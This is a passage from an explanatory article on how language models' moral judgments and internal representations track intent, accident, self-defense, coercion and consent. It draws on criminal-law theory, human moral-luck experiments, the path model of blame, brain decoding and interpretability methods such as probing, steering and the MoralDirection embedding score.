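# Intent, accident and mitigating circumstances in language models' moral judgments and representations

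## What it means for a model to track intent and circumstance

When people judge a harmful act, they weigh the harm itself along with what the agent intended, what the agent knew and the agent's situation. Criminal law grades offenses by many of the same facts. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now make moral judgments too. Researchers test whether those judgments change with the agent's intent, knowledge and situation, and whether the models represent these facts internally.

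Five versions of one story illustrate how to test whether a model tracks intent and circumstance. Each begins with "Dan swung his fist and broke Omar's nose," and only the next sentence differs.

| Version | Second sentence | Usual verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate | He wanted to hurt Omar. | Wrong, and Dan deserves the blame |
| Accidental | He was swatting at a wasp and did not know Omar was behind him. | Bad luck, with little or no blame |
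| Self-defense | Omar was strangling him. | Permissible |
| Under threat | A man had threatened to beat him unless he hit Omar. | Wrong, but Dan deserves less blame |
| With consent | The two of them had agreed to box. | Permissible |

The blow and the injury are the same in every row, but the verdicts range from condemnation to acquittal. The tone of the wording is a poor guide to the verdict. "Strangling" is the most violent word in the table, yet it appears in the self-defense version, where Dan is cleared. A program that scored texts by how unpleasant their words are would probably rate that version the worst of the five.

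People's survey answers change in the same way. In *Morality is Contextual* (Morlat, Nahon and colleagues, 2025), 101 people responded to 300 scenarios with blame, support or neutrality. When a farmer shot a stranger who was walking toward his barn late at night, 59% of the responses were support and 18% were blame, although "shoots a stranger" on its own sounds like a plain crime.

A *verdict-reversing factor* is a fact about an agent's mind or situation that turns condemnation of a harm into acquittal, or the reverse. Experimenters usually study these factors with *vignettes*, short written scenarios in which they change one or a few facts and ask for a judgment. The most controlled version is the *minimal pair*, two texts that differ in only a few words. For example, "He swatted at a wasp, knowing Omar was behind him" describes a reckless act, but adding "not" before "knowing" makes it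 an accident.

### Justifications, excuses and consent

The legal philosopher John Gardner, in *Justification, Excuse, and Mitigation in Criminal Law*, starts from the question "Why did you hit him?" A man who replies that he had to protect himself offers a *justification*, because he claims that hitting was the right thing to do in the circumstances. If he replies instead that he lost his temper after an afternoon of taunts, he offers an *excuse*, admitting that he should not have done it and asking for understanding.

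Self-defense is the standard example of a justification. Open Casebook's *Model Penal Code section 3.04*, part of a template for American criminal statutes, permits force when the agent believes it is immediately necessary for protection against unlawful force. So whether self-defense applies depends partly on what the agent believes, even though it looks like a fact about the situation.

Coercion is the clearest excuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Criminal Law* describes an intruder who threatens to shoot a householder unless the householder shoots someone else. The victim's right to life defeats the householder's reasons for staying alive, so the shooting remains wrong, but few people would expect more of anyone in that position. The size of the threat also matters. Dan faced a beating, which was roughly as bad as what Omar suffered. If the man had threatened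 to kill Dan, a broken nose would have been a much lesser evil than Dan's death, and the punch would start to look justified.

Blameless ignorance also excuses people in everyday judgment, though criminal law usually deals with it before considering excuses, by finding that an element of the offense is missing. UMKC School of Law's *Model Penal Code*, a selection from the same template, distinguishes four culpable states of mind, which are acting purposely, knowingly, recklessly or negligently. Dan had none of these only if he had no reason to look behind him. In a crowded kitchen, he might be negligent even if he didn't see the person there.

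Consent needs its own category because theorists disagree about what it does. Simons, in *Actual, apparent and hypothetical consent in tort law*, quotes Heidi Hurd's line that consent turns "a battery into a handshake". Hurd (2024), in *The Normative Force of Consent*, separates accounts on which consent removes any wrong to the person who gives it from accounts on which it only bars that person from complaining later. Gardner lists consent among the justifications. According to the Stanford encyclopedia entry, English statutes require the prosecution to prove the absence of consent for sexual offenses, but treat consent as a defense to some assaults. According to the commentary in the Hawaii Revised Statutes (1972), a boxer who injures an opponent on purpose has a defense, because such injuries are a foreseeable hazard of a lawful sport. Consent has limits, however, and a boxer who kept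 punching after the bell would have a weaker defense.

These distinctions affect which answers from a model are correct. In the self-defense version, a model should give similar answers to "Was it wrong?" and "How much blame does Dan deserve?", but in the version with the threat, its answers should differ. A model is correct to call the coerced punch wrong, so an experimenter who asked only about wrongness could not tell whether the model had taken the threat into account.

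### The tools for looking inside

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), converts them into numbers and predicts what comes next. An *embedding* is the vector, or list of numbers, that a model assigns to a word or a text. Directions among these vectors can carry meaning. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) repeats the standard example, in which subtracting the vector for "queen" from "king" gives roughly the same result as subtracting "woman" from "man". This suggests a direction for gender. Similarly, a moral direction is one along which texts run from bad to good. These regularities are inconsistent. One well-known set of word embeddings solved 75% of the analogies in one test but fewer than 30% in a larger one.

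A *hidden state* is the vector that a model holds at one token after one layer of processing. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026) describes how each layer changes this vector, partly through attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens. The model's answer comes from the hidden state at the last token. Information flows only forward through the text in these models, so the hidden states for "broke Omar's nose" are identical in all five versions of the story. Any difference between the accident and the assault has to appear later, at the words that describe the circumstance or at the point where the model answers.

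A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that predicts one property, such as whether the agent acted intentionally, from a model's hidden states. It computes a weighted sum w·h + b for a hidden state h and converts the result into a probability. The researcher fits the weights w and the constant b on labeled scenarios, then tests the probe on new ones. *Decodability* is how accurately the probe predicts the property, compared with chance.

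*Steering* changes a hidden state while the model runs. The researcher replaces h with h + αv, where v is a direction and α sets the size and sign of the change, and checks whether the answer changes. The direction can come from a probe's weights or from the difference between average hidden states. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) used the second method in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*. They averaged the hidden states for scenarios about one moral concern, such as care or loyalty, and subtracted the average for contrasting scenarios.

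*Activation patching* replaces a model's internal activity on one input with activity from another run. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher copies one piece of the activity from the Louvre run into the Colosseum run and checks whether the answer shifts from Rome toward Paris. If it does, that piece carries information about the landmark. The same procedure could copy activity from the wasp version of Dan's story into the deliberate version, to find which parts of the model soften the verdict.

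### Three claims and the evidence for each

"The model understands that it was an accident" can mean that the model's answer depends on whether it was an accident, that a researcher can read this fact from the model's hidden states, or that the model uses this internal information to reach its answer. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (Yu, Kong and colleagues, 2026), a study of responsibility and blame, treats these as separate questions. Each needs its own experiment.

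To test whether a model's answers track intent or circumstance, researchers can change only the relevant fact and repeat this over many scenarios and phrasings. A high score on a mixed set of moral questions is weaker evidence, since most of those questions may be easy to answer from vocabulary. One scenario from Yu, Kong and colleagues is harder to answer that way. A general orders an artillery strike on either of two abandoned buildings, unaware that workers are cleaning inside one. The platoon leader knows about the workers and picks their building anyway. The soldier who takes the order also knows. All three agents appear in one text with one outcome, so the model cannot judge each of them from the text's overall tone. It has to connect each agent with what that agent knew and was free to do.

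If a model grades the agents correctly, its hidden states must differ between them, because it computes its answers from those states. But the difference could reflect a particular phrase or the upcoming verdict rather than a general record of who knew what. Researchers use probes to test for such a record. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) warns that a probe can score well by memorizing word identities, which is why researchers also run control tasks with random labels. Yu, Kong and colleagues tested their probes on types of scenario absent from the training data and compared them with probes trained on shuffled labels. A probe can also fail when the model has the information but represents it in different terms. Lee and colleagues recount a study of a model trained on the board game Othello, in which probes for black against white pieces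 reached only 62 to 75% accuracy, while probes for "my piece" against "your piece" reached 99%.

A successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe found. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) cites an earlier method, amnesic probing, in which researchers delete the information a probe has located and then measure the model's behavior. Probe accuracy did not reliably predict how much the deletion changed that behavior. Liga and colleagues could tell from hidden states whether a phrase involved a moral standard or another kind, such as prudence or etiquette. But removing the moral direction lowered the preference for the better version of a moral phrase by only 2 to 11% in seven of the eight models tested.

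*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports mismatches in both directions between what probes can decode and what affects the answer in vision models that count objects. In the final layer, probes accurately recovered the count from states that no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, patching certain states flipped the answer, although probes could recover little about the count from them.

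To show that a model uses information about intent, a researcher has to intervene on it, and the intervention needs controls. Yu, Kong and colleagues predicted that strengthening the direction for a factor such as intention would raise blame and weakening it would lower blame, and they compared each change with an equally large change in a random direction. Even a clear result can mislead. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes causal relevance, meaning that changing a component changes the behavior, from causal role, meaning what the component does. The distinction matters here because Liga and colleagues found a single direction that shifts moral, practical and purely descriptive judgments in all 14 of their models. Strengthening that direction would make the model judge Dan more harshly whether or not the direction represented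 his intentions. A better test would predict a narrower effect, for instance that weakening the "intention" direction makes the model judge Dan less harshly without changing its estimate of Omar's injury.

An intervention can also have no effect on a model's verdict even when the model uses the component being tested. Suppose a model condemns an act only when it registers both harm and intent. Copying the intent signal alone into a story without harm would not change the verdict, but deleting that signal from the assault story would. Heimersheim and Nanda explain that patching in one direction tests whether a component is sufficient for a behavior, while patching in the other tests whether it is necessary, so the results can differ. They also describe backup components that take over when a researcher disables the usual ones, which makes an important component look less important than it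 is.

### From agreement to shared concepts

Much of the interest in these experiments comes from a larger argument that models have acquired human moral concepts from text. People's writing is full of blame, apology and excuse, and a model that predicts such writing well should benefit from internal variables for whatever the writing depends on. In *Alignment By Default*, John Wentworth gives a general reason to expect this: a system can predict without tracking every detail if it keeps a compact summary of the facts that matter far away. He asks whether human values are among the things such summaries capture. Whether Dan meant it is a good candidate for such a summary, since it bears on whether he apologizes, whether Omar forgives him and what a judge says three chapters later. The argument also rests on the fact that models' moral judgments often agree with people's.

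Yu, Yi and colleagues distinguish real moral concepts from "moral mimicry", the matching of linguistic patterns without a stable organization behind them. They compared directions in the hidden states of 14 models with human labels on Reddit posts and concluded that the models encode moral concepts "in a way that is isomorphic to human judgment". *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) also concludes that models have structured moral representations, learned "from distributional statistics alone".

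A model's agreement with people's moral judgments is weak evidence that it has moral concepts. It could agree because it has something like the concept of a wrong, or because it has learned which words tend to accompany condemnation. Both explanations predict the same answers when the wording matches the verdict, as in "murdered his neighbor" and "comforted a crying child". Steering experiments like those of Yu, Yi and colleagues go further by showing that a direction in a model's activations can influence what it says. But their directions separate texts by moral topic, and texts about loyalty also differ in vocabulary from texts about harm, so the directions may reflect vocabulary rather than moral concepts.

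Other findings lend some support to the second explanation. *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (2026) compared models with a reference built from 251,334 human judgments of everyday actions and found that the models preserved human moral categories only weakly. *The Moralization Corpus* (2025) examined a related task, detecting moralizing language. It suggests that models rely on surface cues while people catch subtler cases, although models and people reached directly opposite decisions on only twelve passages.

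The two explanations predict different judgments of Dan and Omar. If a model condemns the boxer as harshly as the attacker, its agreement with people on easier cases probably depended heavily on vocabulary. If it distinguishes all five versions, that rules out a crude form of the vocabulary explanation but not a subtler one, because phrases like "by accident" and "in self-defense" also tend to accompany acquittal. The second sentences in the table avoid those phrases for this reason. The comparison also depends on how people judge each version, and experiments that vary belief and outcome separately have found that people do not fully forgive accidents.

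## How people judge accidents, attempts and excused harms

Psychologists study accidents by varying an agent's belief and the outcome independently. In their best-known story, Grace is touring a chemical plant with a friend and puts white powder in the friend's coffee. Depending on the version, she believes the powder is sugar or believes it is poison, and the friend lives or dies. Young, Cushman, Hauser and Saxe used this design in a 2007 brain-imaging study, and others have reused it many times since. Participants in *Preserved intention understanding during moral judgments in schizophrenia*, for example, read 24 stories of this kind in German and rated how permissible each act was.

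### Belief, outcome and their interaction

The design produces four versions of each story. The ratings in the last column are made-up numbers, included only to show the arithmetic.

| Version | Grace believes | The powder is | The friend | Made-up blame rating (0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral act | Sugar | Sugar | Lives | 1 |
| Accidental harm | Sugar | Poison | Dies | 3 |
| Attempted harm | Poison | Sugar | Lives | 7 |
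| Intended harm | Poison | Poison | Dies | 8 |

The effect of belief is the average rating when Grace believes the powder is poison minus the average when she believes it is sugar, or (7 + 8)/2 − (1 + 3)/2 = 5.5. The effect of outcome is the average when the friend dies minus the average when the friend lives, or (3 + 8)/2 − (1 + 7)/2 = 1.5. The interaction measures how much the effect of the outcome depends on Grace's belief. The death adds one point when she believes the powder is poison and two points when she believes it is sugar, so the interaction is (8 − 7) − (3 − 1) = −1.

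Real ratings also show a large effect of intent and a smaller effect of harm. *Decoding moral judgments from neural representations of intentions* (Koster-Hale, Saxe and colleagues, 2013) reports blame ratings for intentional harms, accidental harms and neutral acts, measured in standard deviations from each participant's own average. Intentional harms averaged 1.2, accidental harms −0.38 and neutral acts −0.80. The gap between intentional and accidental harms was 1.58, and the gap between accidental harms and neutral acts was 0.42, about a quarter as large. The second gap is only a rough estimate of the outcome's effect, because the neutral acts were ordinary ones such as eating lunch, rather than versions of the same accidents in which no harm occurred.

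People usually judge failed attempts to harm more harshly than accidents, but less harshly than intentional harms that succeed. According to *Temporal Dynamics of the Integration of Intention and Outcome*, people find it less permissible and more blameworthy to try to kill someone and fail than to kill someone by accident. The same paper describes a significant interaction between intention and outcome in several earlier experiments with healthy adults. In *Increased moral condemnation of accidental harm in institutionalized adolescents*, the effect sizes, on a scale from 0 to 1, were 0.76 for intention, 0.65 for outcome and 0.31 for the interaction.

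Interactions in this design are easy to misread. If most people already give the intended poisoning the harshest possible rating when the friend survives, they can't rate it more harshly when the friend dies. An interaction will then appear even if people care about the death equally whether or not the poisoning was intended.

The interaction also coincides with whether Grace is mistaken. Her belief is false in the accidental and attempted versions and true in the other two. Rearranging the formula gives (8 + 1) − (7 + 3), the total for the true beliefs minus the total for the false ones, which is again −1. So the ratings alone cannot show whether people weigh outcomes differently for guilty and innocent agents or judge mistaken agents more harshly. Anyone looking for this interaction inside a language model would face the same problem.

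### Wrongness, blame and punishment

The size of the outcome effect depends on whether people are asked about wrongness or punishment. *Crime and punishment* (Cushman, 2008) illustrates this with two drunk drivers, Hal and Peter, who both lose control on an icy road. Hal hits a tree and Peter hits a girl. In Massachusetts, Hal could expect a $250 fine, while Peter faced at least two and a half years in prison. Their driving seems equally wrong, but few people would want to give them the same punishment.

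Cushman tested this intuition by splitting intent into belief and desire. In one story, Jenny is welding in a sculpture class while a partner holds the metal. The versions vary whether she wants to burn her partner's hand or only to join the metal, whether she thinks the heat will reach the hand, and whether the partner gets burned or lets go in time. Cushman wrote eight such stories, each with eight versions. Each group of 160 people answered one question about them. The table gives the share of the variation between versions that each factor explained.

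| Question | Belief | Desire | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| How wrong was it? | 62% | 21% | 3% |
| Was it permissible? | 63% | 21% | 3% |
| How much blame? | 50% | 13% | 22% |
| How much punishment? | 38% | 30% | 20% |

The outcome hardly affected judgments of wrongness and permissibility, but it explained about a fifth of the variation in blame and punishment. Belief mattered more than desire for every question. In Cushman's example, serving a guest cake that you believe is poisoned is wrong even if you wish the guest no harm, but serving it is not wrong if you hope it is poisoned but have no belief that it is.

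These percentages describe average ratings for each version, each from at least ten people, so they do not show how much individuals disagreed. Unlike the Grace-type studies, they show almost no interaction between intent and outcome. Intent raised blame about as much when nobody was hurt as when someone was. This contradicts the older theory that people blame only those who have caused harm, which predicts no blame for a failed attempt.

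Cushman explains this by proposing that people use two separate processes. In one, they start from the agent's mind and condemn a guilty belief or desire, which determines their judgments of wrongness. In the other, they start from a harm and look for whoever caused it. Judgments of blame and punishment depend on both. The two processes give conflicting results for accidents, and Cushman notes that the 2007 imaging study found signs of mental conflict only for accidental harms.

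In a further experiment, a runner named Brown sprinkles poppy seeds on a rival's salad, wrongly convinced that the rival is fatally allergic to them. In one version the rival is fine, and in the other the rival dies from an allergy to hazelnuts that were already in the salad. Brown does the same thing in both, yet 34.5% of people gave him no prison time when the rival died, compared with 19.5% when the rival lived. In a second sample the figures were 45% and 16%. This difference is hard to explain with a single process. On Cushman's account, people respond to the death by looking for its cause, and some stop once they find the hazelnuts, without considering what Brown was trying to do. When nobody dies, they have no cause to look for and so aren't distracted. Cushman cautions that the result comes from one pair of stories.

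Comparisons between language models and people should use the same moral question. If a model's answers about wrongness don't depend on the outcome, they resemble human answers, but people's answers about punishment usually do depend on it.

### Why a bad outcome makes people harsher

Cushman's stories don't mention whether Jenny took any care. *Moral luck and the roles of outcome and negligence in moral judgments* (Nobes, Panagiotaki and Martin, 2023) argues that readers infer this from the outcome. When the partner gets burned, readers may think that Jenny should have asked the teacher whether the metal would get hot, or told the partner to wear gloves. When nobody gets hurt, they hardly consider whether she was careful. On this view, people blame Jenny mostly for the carelessness they infer, and the burn itself adds little blame.

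This dispute bears on the philosophical puzzle of *moral luck*. Most people accept that we should judge agents only for what they control, yet they seem to judge a drunk driver who hits someone more harshly than one who, by luck, does not. This looks like evidence that ordinary moral judgment is inconsistent. If people are responding to perceived carelessness, the inconsistency is smaller, or at least of a different kind.

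Kneer and Machery, in *No luck for moral luck*, used a story about two mothers to test whether outcomes affect moral judgments. Each mother leaves her two-year-old son beside a full bath for five minutes while she answers the phone. Anna returns to find her son drowned, while Beth finds hers standing where she left him. When each participant read about only one mother, the outcome affected all four kinds of judgment. When participants read about both and rated them one after the other, the vast majority judged the mothers equally blameworthy and their actions equally wrong. The outcome still affected judgments about punishment more than the other judgments.

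Kneer and Machery conclude that the puzzle disappears once people reflect, but that may be too strong. Putting the stories side by side makes it obvious that only luck separates Anna from Beth, so some participants may have matched their ratings to look consistent. Still, people also tend to reject moral luck when researchers ask about it in general terms. Kneer and Machery cite earlier studies in which 63% to 90% of participants did so.

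The two formats matter when researchers compare models with people. A model that sees one version per conversation is like the participants who read about only one mother. If it assigns more blame when the outcome is worse, it may be judging just as people do when they read one story, even though it would look biased next to people who read both.

Kneer and Machery also asked how the outcome affects participants who see only one version, and they attribute the effect to hindsight. After reading that the boy drowned, people think drowning was more likely all along, so they conclude that Anna should have seen the risk. Kneer and Machery found no evidence that people attributed different knowledge or awareness of risk to the two mothers. They mention a competing explanation from Young, Nichols and Saxe (2010), that people blame unlucky agents because those agents hold a false belief. That explanation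 fits Grace, who wrongly believes the powder is sugar, but it fits less well when the agent is careless and may never have thought about the danger.

*They Should Have Known Better* (Nobes and Martin, 2021) varied carelessness directly. In its story, a driver, Cynthia, steers through a huge pile of leaves because her little brother asks her to. The pile contains either sticks or two hidden children, whom the car kills. Each of the 343 participants read one version, which described Cynthia as careful, negligent or reckless, or gave no information about how careful she was.

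Blame depended far more on carelessness than on outcome. The children's deaths raised blame by only 0.94 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Nobes and Martin estimated that 0.78 points of that rise occurred because the deaths led participants to rate Cynthia as more negligent. The part due directly to the outcome was 0.13 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Participants who learned nothing about Cynthia's care blamed her about as much as those who read that she was negligent, so leaving out any mention of precautions does not make readers see an accident as blameless.

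Punishment, by contrast, rose by 5.35 points when the children died, with 4.54 points coming directly from the outcome and only 0.64 through perceived negligence. When Cynthia was negligent or reckless and killed the children, 71 of 89 people wanted her jailed for at least a few weeks. When she was just as careless but hit only sticks, 4 of 84 did, and when she was careful but the children died, 14 of 41 did. Most people seem to require both carelessness and a bad result before they punish severely.

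The negligence account is weakest on the direction of cause. People who are upset by a death may decide to blame Cynthia first and then call her negligent to justify it. Mark Alicke has long defended a view of this kind. *Mental states* (Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues, 2026) describes one of his experiments, in which a speeding driver causes an accident. People attributed worse mental states, such as recklessness, to the driver when he was hurrying home to hide cocaine than when he was hurrying to hide an anniversary present. The driving was the same, so dislike of the driver had apparently affected how people judged his state of mind. An analysis that traces an effect from outcome through negligence to blame cannot rule this out, because the same people rated both negligence and blame.

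But varying Cynthia's care provides stronger evidence, because the researchers controlled it. Information about precautions changes blame a great deal, which Cushman's two processes do not predict when intent stays constant. Kneer and Machery's results and Nobes and Martin's also separate punishment from blame, which Cushman grouped together. The most defensible reading is that outcomes affect punishment directly and affect blame mostly by changing how careless the agent seems.

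It is less clear whether people are wrong to infer carelessness from a bad result. Accidents happen more often to careless people, so a death is some evidence that the agent took a risk. Kneer and Machery reply that law and ethics define negligence by the risk at the time of the act. Anna and Beth took the same risk, because their stories are identical until each mother comes back.

### Differences between people

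The weight people give to intent varies with age, attention and culture, although researchers often speak of "the human pattern" as if it were fixed. Kupfer and colleagues report that three-year-olds often blame accidental and intentional harms equally. By four or five, children become less likely to call an accident naughty, but they still judge punishment by the outcome until about seven. Adults between roughly 60 and 90 condemn accidents more than younger adults do and infer more negligence.

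Distraction has a similar effect. People who do a second task while judging can still tell whether a harm was accidental, but they judge accidents more harshly. Their judgments of failed attempts do not change. One explanation is that forgiving an accident takes effort, because people have to let the innocent intent override their reaction to the injury. People can therefore recognize that a harm was accidental without giving that fact full weight, and a model could do the same.

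People do not universally judge failed attempts more severely than accidents, either. Nobes and colleagues discuss a study in which the Yasawan people of Fiji did the opposite. In one of the study's stories, a man at a crowded party trips and hits a seated guest in the face. The original researchers inferred that Yasawans care more about outcomes than intentions. Nobes and colleagues think Yasawans may instead expect people to watch where they are going. The study cannot distinguish between these explanations without information about how careful the man was.

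Because of this variation, a model's answers could resemble those of one population and not another. A comparison with American internet users, who took part in much of this research, is therefore weaker evidence about whether the model matches people in general.

### The path model of blame

In the *path model* of blame, which Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe published in 2014, people assign blame by answering a series of questions about these facts in a particular order. Dan's punch can illustrate the questions.

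People first consider causation. When someone has broken Omar's nose, they ask whether Dan did it. If another guest threw the punch, they stop considering Dan.

If Dan caused the injury, people ask whether he did it intentionally. Their answer depends partly on morality, since people are more likely to call a foreseen side effect intentional when it is bad than when it is good. But the story usually makes the answer clear. Dan meant to hit Omar in every version except the one with the wasp.

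When an act is intentional, people consider the agent's reasons. If he wanted to hurt Omar, his reason is bad and they blame him fully. If he was stopping Omar from strangling him, his reason is good and they blame him little or not at all. If he acted to avoid a beating from a third person, the blame falls somewhere in between.

When a harm is unintentional, as when Dan hit Omar, there are no reasons to evaluate, so people ask whether he should have prevented the injury and whether he could have. The first question is about *obligation*. In a crowded kitchen, Dan ought to look around before swinging at a wasp. The second is about *capacity*, which, as Nobes and colleagues explain, means being able both to foresee the harm and to physically stop it. If Omar had crept up silently, Dan could not have foreseen the injury, and the model predicts little or no blame. The capacity to foresee harm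 is also the basis of negligence in law, so negligence fits naturally into the model but not into Cushman's theory.

In the model, outcomes directly add little blame. The evidence cited for this is that outcome effects are often small. An analysis of many earlier studies found an average correlation of only 0.17 between the severity of an outcome and blame. Nobes and colleagues accept most of this, but their negligence account gives outcomes a larger indirect role and also covers wrongness and punishment.

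Attempts and acts done in self-defense or under coercion fit the path model less neatly. In an attempted poisoning, nobody is hurt, so the attempt itself has to count as the event that starts the model's series of questions. Acts done in self-defense or under coercion are both intentional with mitigating reasons, and the model lowers blame for both in the same way. It can explain why Dan deserves less blame when someone threatens him, but it does not determine whether the punch was still wrong, so it cannot separate an excuse from a justification.

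The path model is useful for studying language models because it identifies the facts that a system would have to distinguish. A language model that treated "unintentional" as "blameless" would not blame Dan in the crowded kitchen, while one that considered only the injury would blame him even if Omar had crept up on him. To match people's judgments, a language model would need to distinguish carelessness from both malice and bad luck.

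### Self-defense and coercion

Human experiments have revealed much more about how people judge accidents than about how they judge defensive or coerced harm. In the research on moral luck, the closest case to self-defense is a vignette in which Peter Garmess comes home early and hears noises upstairs, knowing that his wife and daughter are away. He gets his gun, opens his daughter's bedroom door, sees a shadow move and fires, killing a man named Lawrence Drake.

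In 1989, Alicke and Davis gave people this story with one of two endings, in which Drake turned out to be either a burglar or an innocent family friend. Nobes and colleagues report the average ratings, on scales from 0 to 10.

| Person killed | Blame | Punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Burglar | 3.61 | 2.53 |
| Family friend | 5.78 | 4.53 |

Garmess had the same evidence and the same belief in both versions, yet blame rose by 2.17 points and punishment by 2.00 when the victim was a friend. The ratings for killing the burglar are low but well above zero, so people did not treat the suspicion of a burglary as a complete defense. The story is an imperfect test of self-defense because Drake never attacked anyone. It combines a possible justification with a possible mistake, and people may have been reacting to how hastily Garmess fired.

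Researchers later changed the weapon to test whether carelessness explained the ratings. When Enzle and Hawkins armed Garmess with a baseball bat instead of a gun, people blamed him equally for killing the burglar and the friend. Enzle and Hawkins concluded that outcomes matter only when the agent has already taken a serious risk. Mazzocco and colleagues repeated the experiment and found that the friend's death increased blame with either weapon, and slightly increased it even when Garmess was unarmed and only called out.

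Nobes and colleagues repeated the comparison with 300 people. This time, neither the weapon nor the victim's identity made much difference, but participants who thought Garmess was negligent judged him more harshly on every question. In a second experiment with 241 people, they made the contrasts larger, so that Garmess was either armed or unarmed and the suspected intruder was either harmed or unharmed. The outcome then had a strong direct effect on punishment, as in the story of Cynthia and the leaves.

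Whether people accept a justification also depends on who offers it. Kupfer and colleagues describe a study by Monroe and Malle of strongly partisan Americans. When participants learned that a violation was accidental, or that it was intentional but had a good reason such as self-defense, they reduced their blame less if the wrongdoer belonged to the other political camp. Researchers testing whether a model gives self-defense its proper weight should therefore keep the agent's identity constant.

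These experiments provide even less evidence about coercion. Koster-Hale and colleagues list coercion and self-defense among the external constraints that affect blame and permissibility, but their stories vary only whether the harm was intentional. None of the experiments by Cushman, by Kneer and Machery, or by Nobes and colleagues varied threats. The path model predicts that a threat should lower blame, and the theory of excuses predicts that the act should stay wrong, but neither predicts how much blame should fall. If a model lowers its blame rating for Dan by three points because of a threat, a researcher cannot tell from this work whether people would lower theirs by one point or five. Researchers could find out by collecting human ratings for the same vignettes and varying the size of the threat.

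### Reading intent from brain activity

Koster-Hale and colleagues tried to tell from people's brain activity whether a harm in a story was intentional or accidental. They focused on four regions that are more active when people think about other people's thoughts. Earlier studies had linked one of these regions, the *right temporoparietal junction* (above and behind the right ear), to forgiving accidents.

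A brain scanner divides a region into small blocks called voxels and measures activity in each, so every story produces a pattern across the region. The researchers split each person's scans into two halves and checked whether the average pattern for accidental harms in one half was more similar to the accidental pattern in the other half than to the intentional one. They did the same for intentional harms. If patterns from the same category are more alike, the region carries information about whether a harm was accidental or intentional. This method is a simple linear decoder, similar to a linear probe.

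Across three experiments with 53 adults, only the right temporoparietal junction distinguished intentional from accidental harm. The average similarity between activity patterns, measured as a transformed correlation, was 0.96 for matching categories and 0.81 for mismatched ones. The difference was reliable but not large. Among the 29 participants with usable moral ratings, those with more distinct patterns also tended to judge intentional and accidental harm more differently (r = 0.6).

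The second and third experiments guarded against some simpler explanations. In the first, phrases such as "you had no idea" and "you definitely knew" revealed the intent, so the region might have been responding to those words. The other two kept the grammar and mental verbs the same and changed only what the person believed, for instance that some ground beef was safe or that it was rotten. In the third, participants answered true-or-false questions about the story and made no moral judgments, so the pattern is less likely to have merely reflected the answer they were about to give.

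Yet the region did not seem to hold a general record of intent. Its patterns did not distinguish failed attempts from neutral acts, although those differ in intent just as accidental and intentional harms do, nor did they distinguish true beliefs from false ones. The first result is evidence against the explanation that the region was reacting to words like "rotten", since that reaction should also have appeared in stories without harm. But it also means that the researchers decoded something narrower than "this person meant harm", perhaps whether someone who caused harm had meant to. A probe trained only on accidental and intentional harms in a language model could have the same limitation, which testing it on failed attempts would reveal.

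A fourth experiment shows why a decoder's failure is also hard to interpret. In 16 autistic adults, none of the four regions showed distinct patterns for accidental and intentional harm. Yet those who gave usable ratings blamed intentional harms far more, with an average of 1.0 for intentional harms and −0.23 for accidental ones. They judged accidents somewhat more harshly than the comparison group did, but they clearly used the distinction. Their brains must therefore have held the information in a place or form that the method missed.

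Decoding also leaves open whether the region contributes to the judgment. *Cathodal Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation on the Right Temporo-Parietal Junction* notes that brain imaging in general provides only correlational evidence. To test for a causal role, researchers have passed a weak electric current through the scalp. In *Modulation of Neural Activity in the Temporoparietal Junction*, this changed how beliefs affected participants' moral judgments. Koster-Hale and colleagues cite an earlier study in which disrupting the right temporoparietal junction made people rely less on the agent's mental state. These results show that the region contributes to moral judgment, but they don't show whether the decoded pattern does, because the current affects a whole patch of cortex. In a language model, researchers can alter a single direction in a hidden state without changing the rest.

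## Moral scores from directions in embedding space

Researchers looked for moral directions in language models before chatbots could give moral verdicts. Their best-known method, MoralDirection, places any phrase on a line from bad to good. *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases* (Schramowski, Turan and colleagues, 2021) applied it to BERT, a small 2018 model that turns text into vectors but cannot hold a conversation. The method is now mainly of historical interest, but later studies of hidden states use the same idea and share some of its problems.

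### How MoralDirection works

In an earlier version, *BERT has a Moral Compass* (Schramowski, Turan and colleagues, 2019) compared the embedding of a question such as "Should I kill people?" with the embeddings of a "yes" and a "no" answer. The score was cos(yes, question) − cos(no, question), where cos is *cosine similarity*, a measure of how closely two vectors point in the same direction (1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular). A positive score meant that the question was closer to "yes" than to "no".

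MoralDirection dispenses with the answers and works in five steps:

1. Choose 64 verbs. Some are pleasant ("smile", "comfort"), some are harmful ("murder", "poison") and some are fairly neutral ("eat", "travel").
2. Put each verb into ten question templates, such as "Should I …?", "Is it okay to …?" and "Is it polite to …?"
3. Compute an embedding for each question and average the ten embeddings, which leaves one vector per verb.
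4. Run a *principal component analysis*, which finds the direction along which the 64 vectors differ most. Call the unit vector in this direction m.
5. Score any new phrase by projecting its embedding u onto that direction, which means computing u · m. Dividing by the score of "kill people", the most extreme phrase, keeps the results between −1 and 1.

The fourth step finds a moral direction without referring to morality. The templates are the same for every verb, so the largest remaining difference is between the good verbs and the bad ones. This direction accounted for 25.64% of the variance. The second and third components had almost no correlation with human judgments (0.03 and −0.01).

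The results depend heavily on the choice of verbs. Schramowski and colleagues also drew three random sets of common verbs, for which the first component's correlations with human judgments were 0.64, 0.60 and −0.01. A different set of clearly good and bad verbs gave almost the same scores as the original set (r = 0.92). The method therefore needs verbs from both moral extremes. But most of the good verbs are also pleasant and most of the bad ones unpleasant, so the direction could be measuring pleasantness.

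### How the scores compare with people's answers

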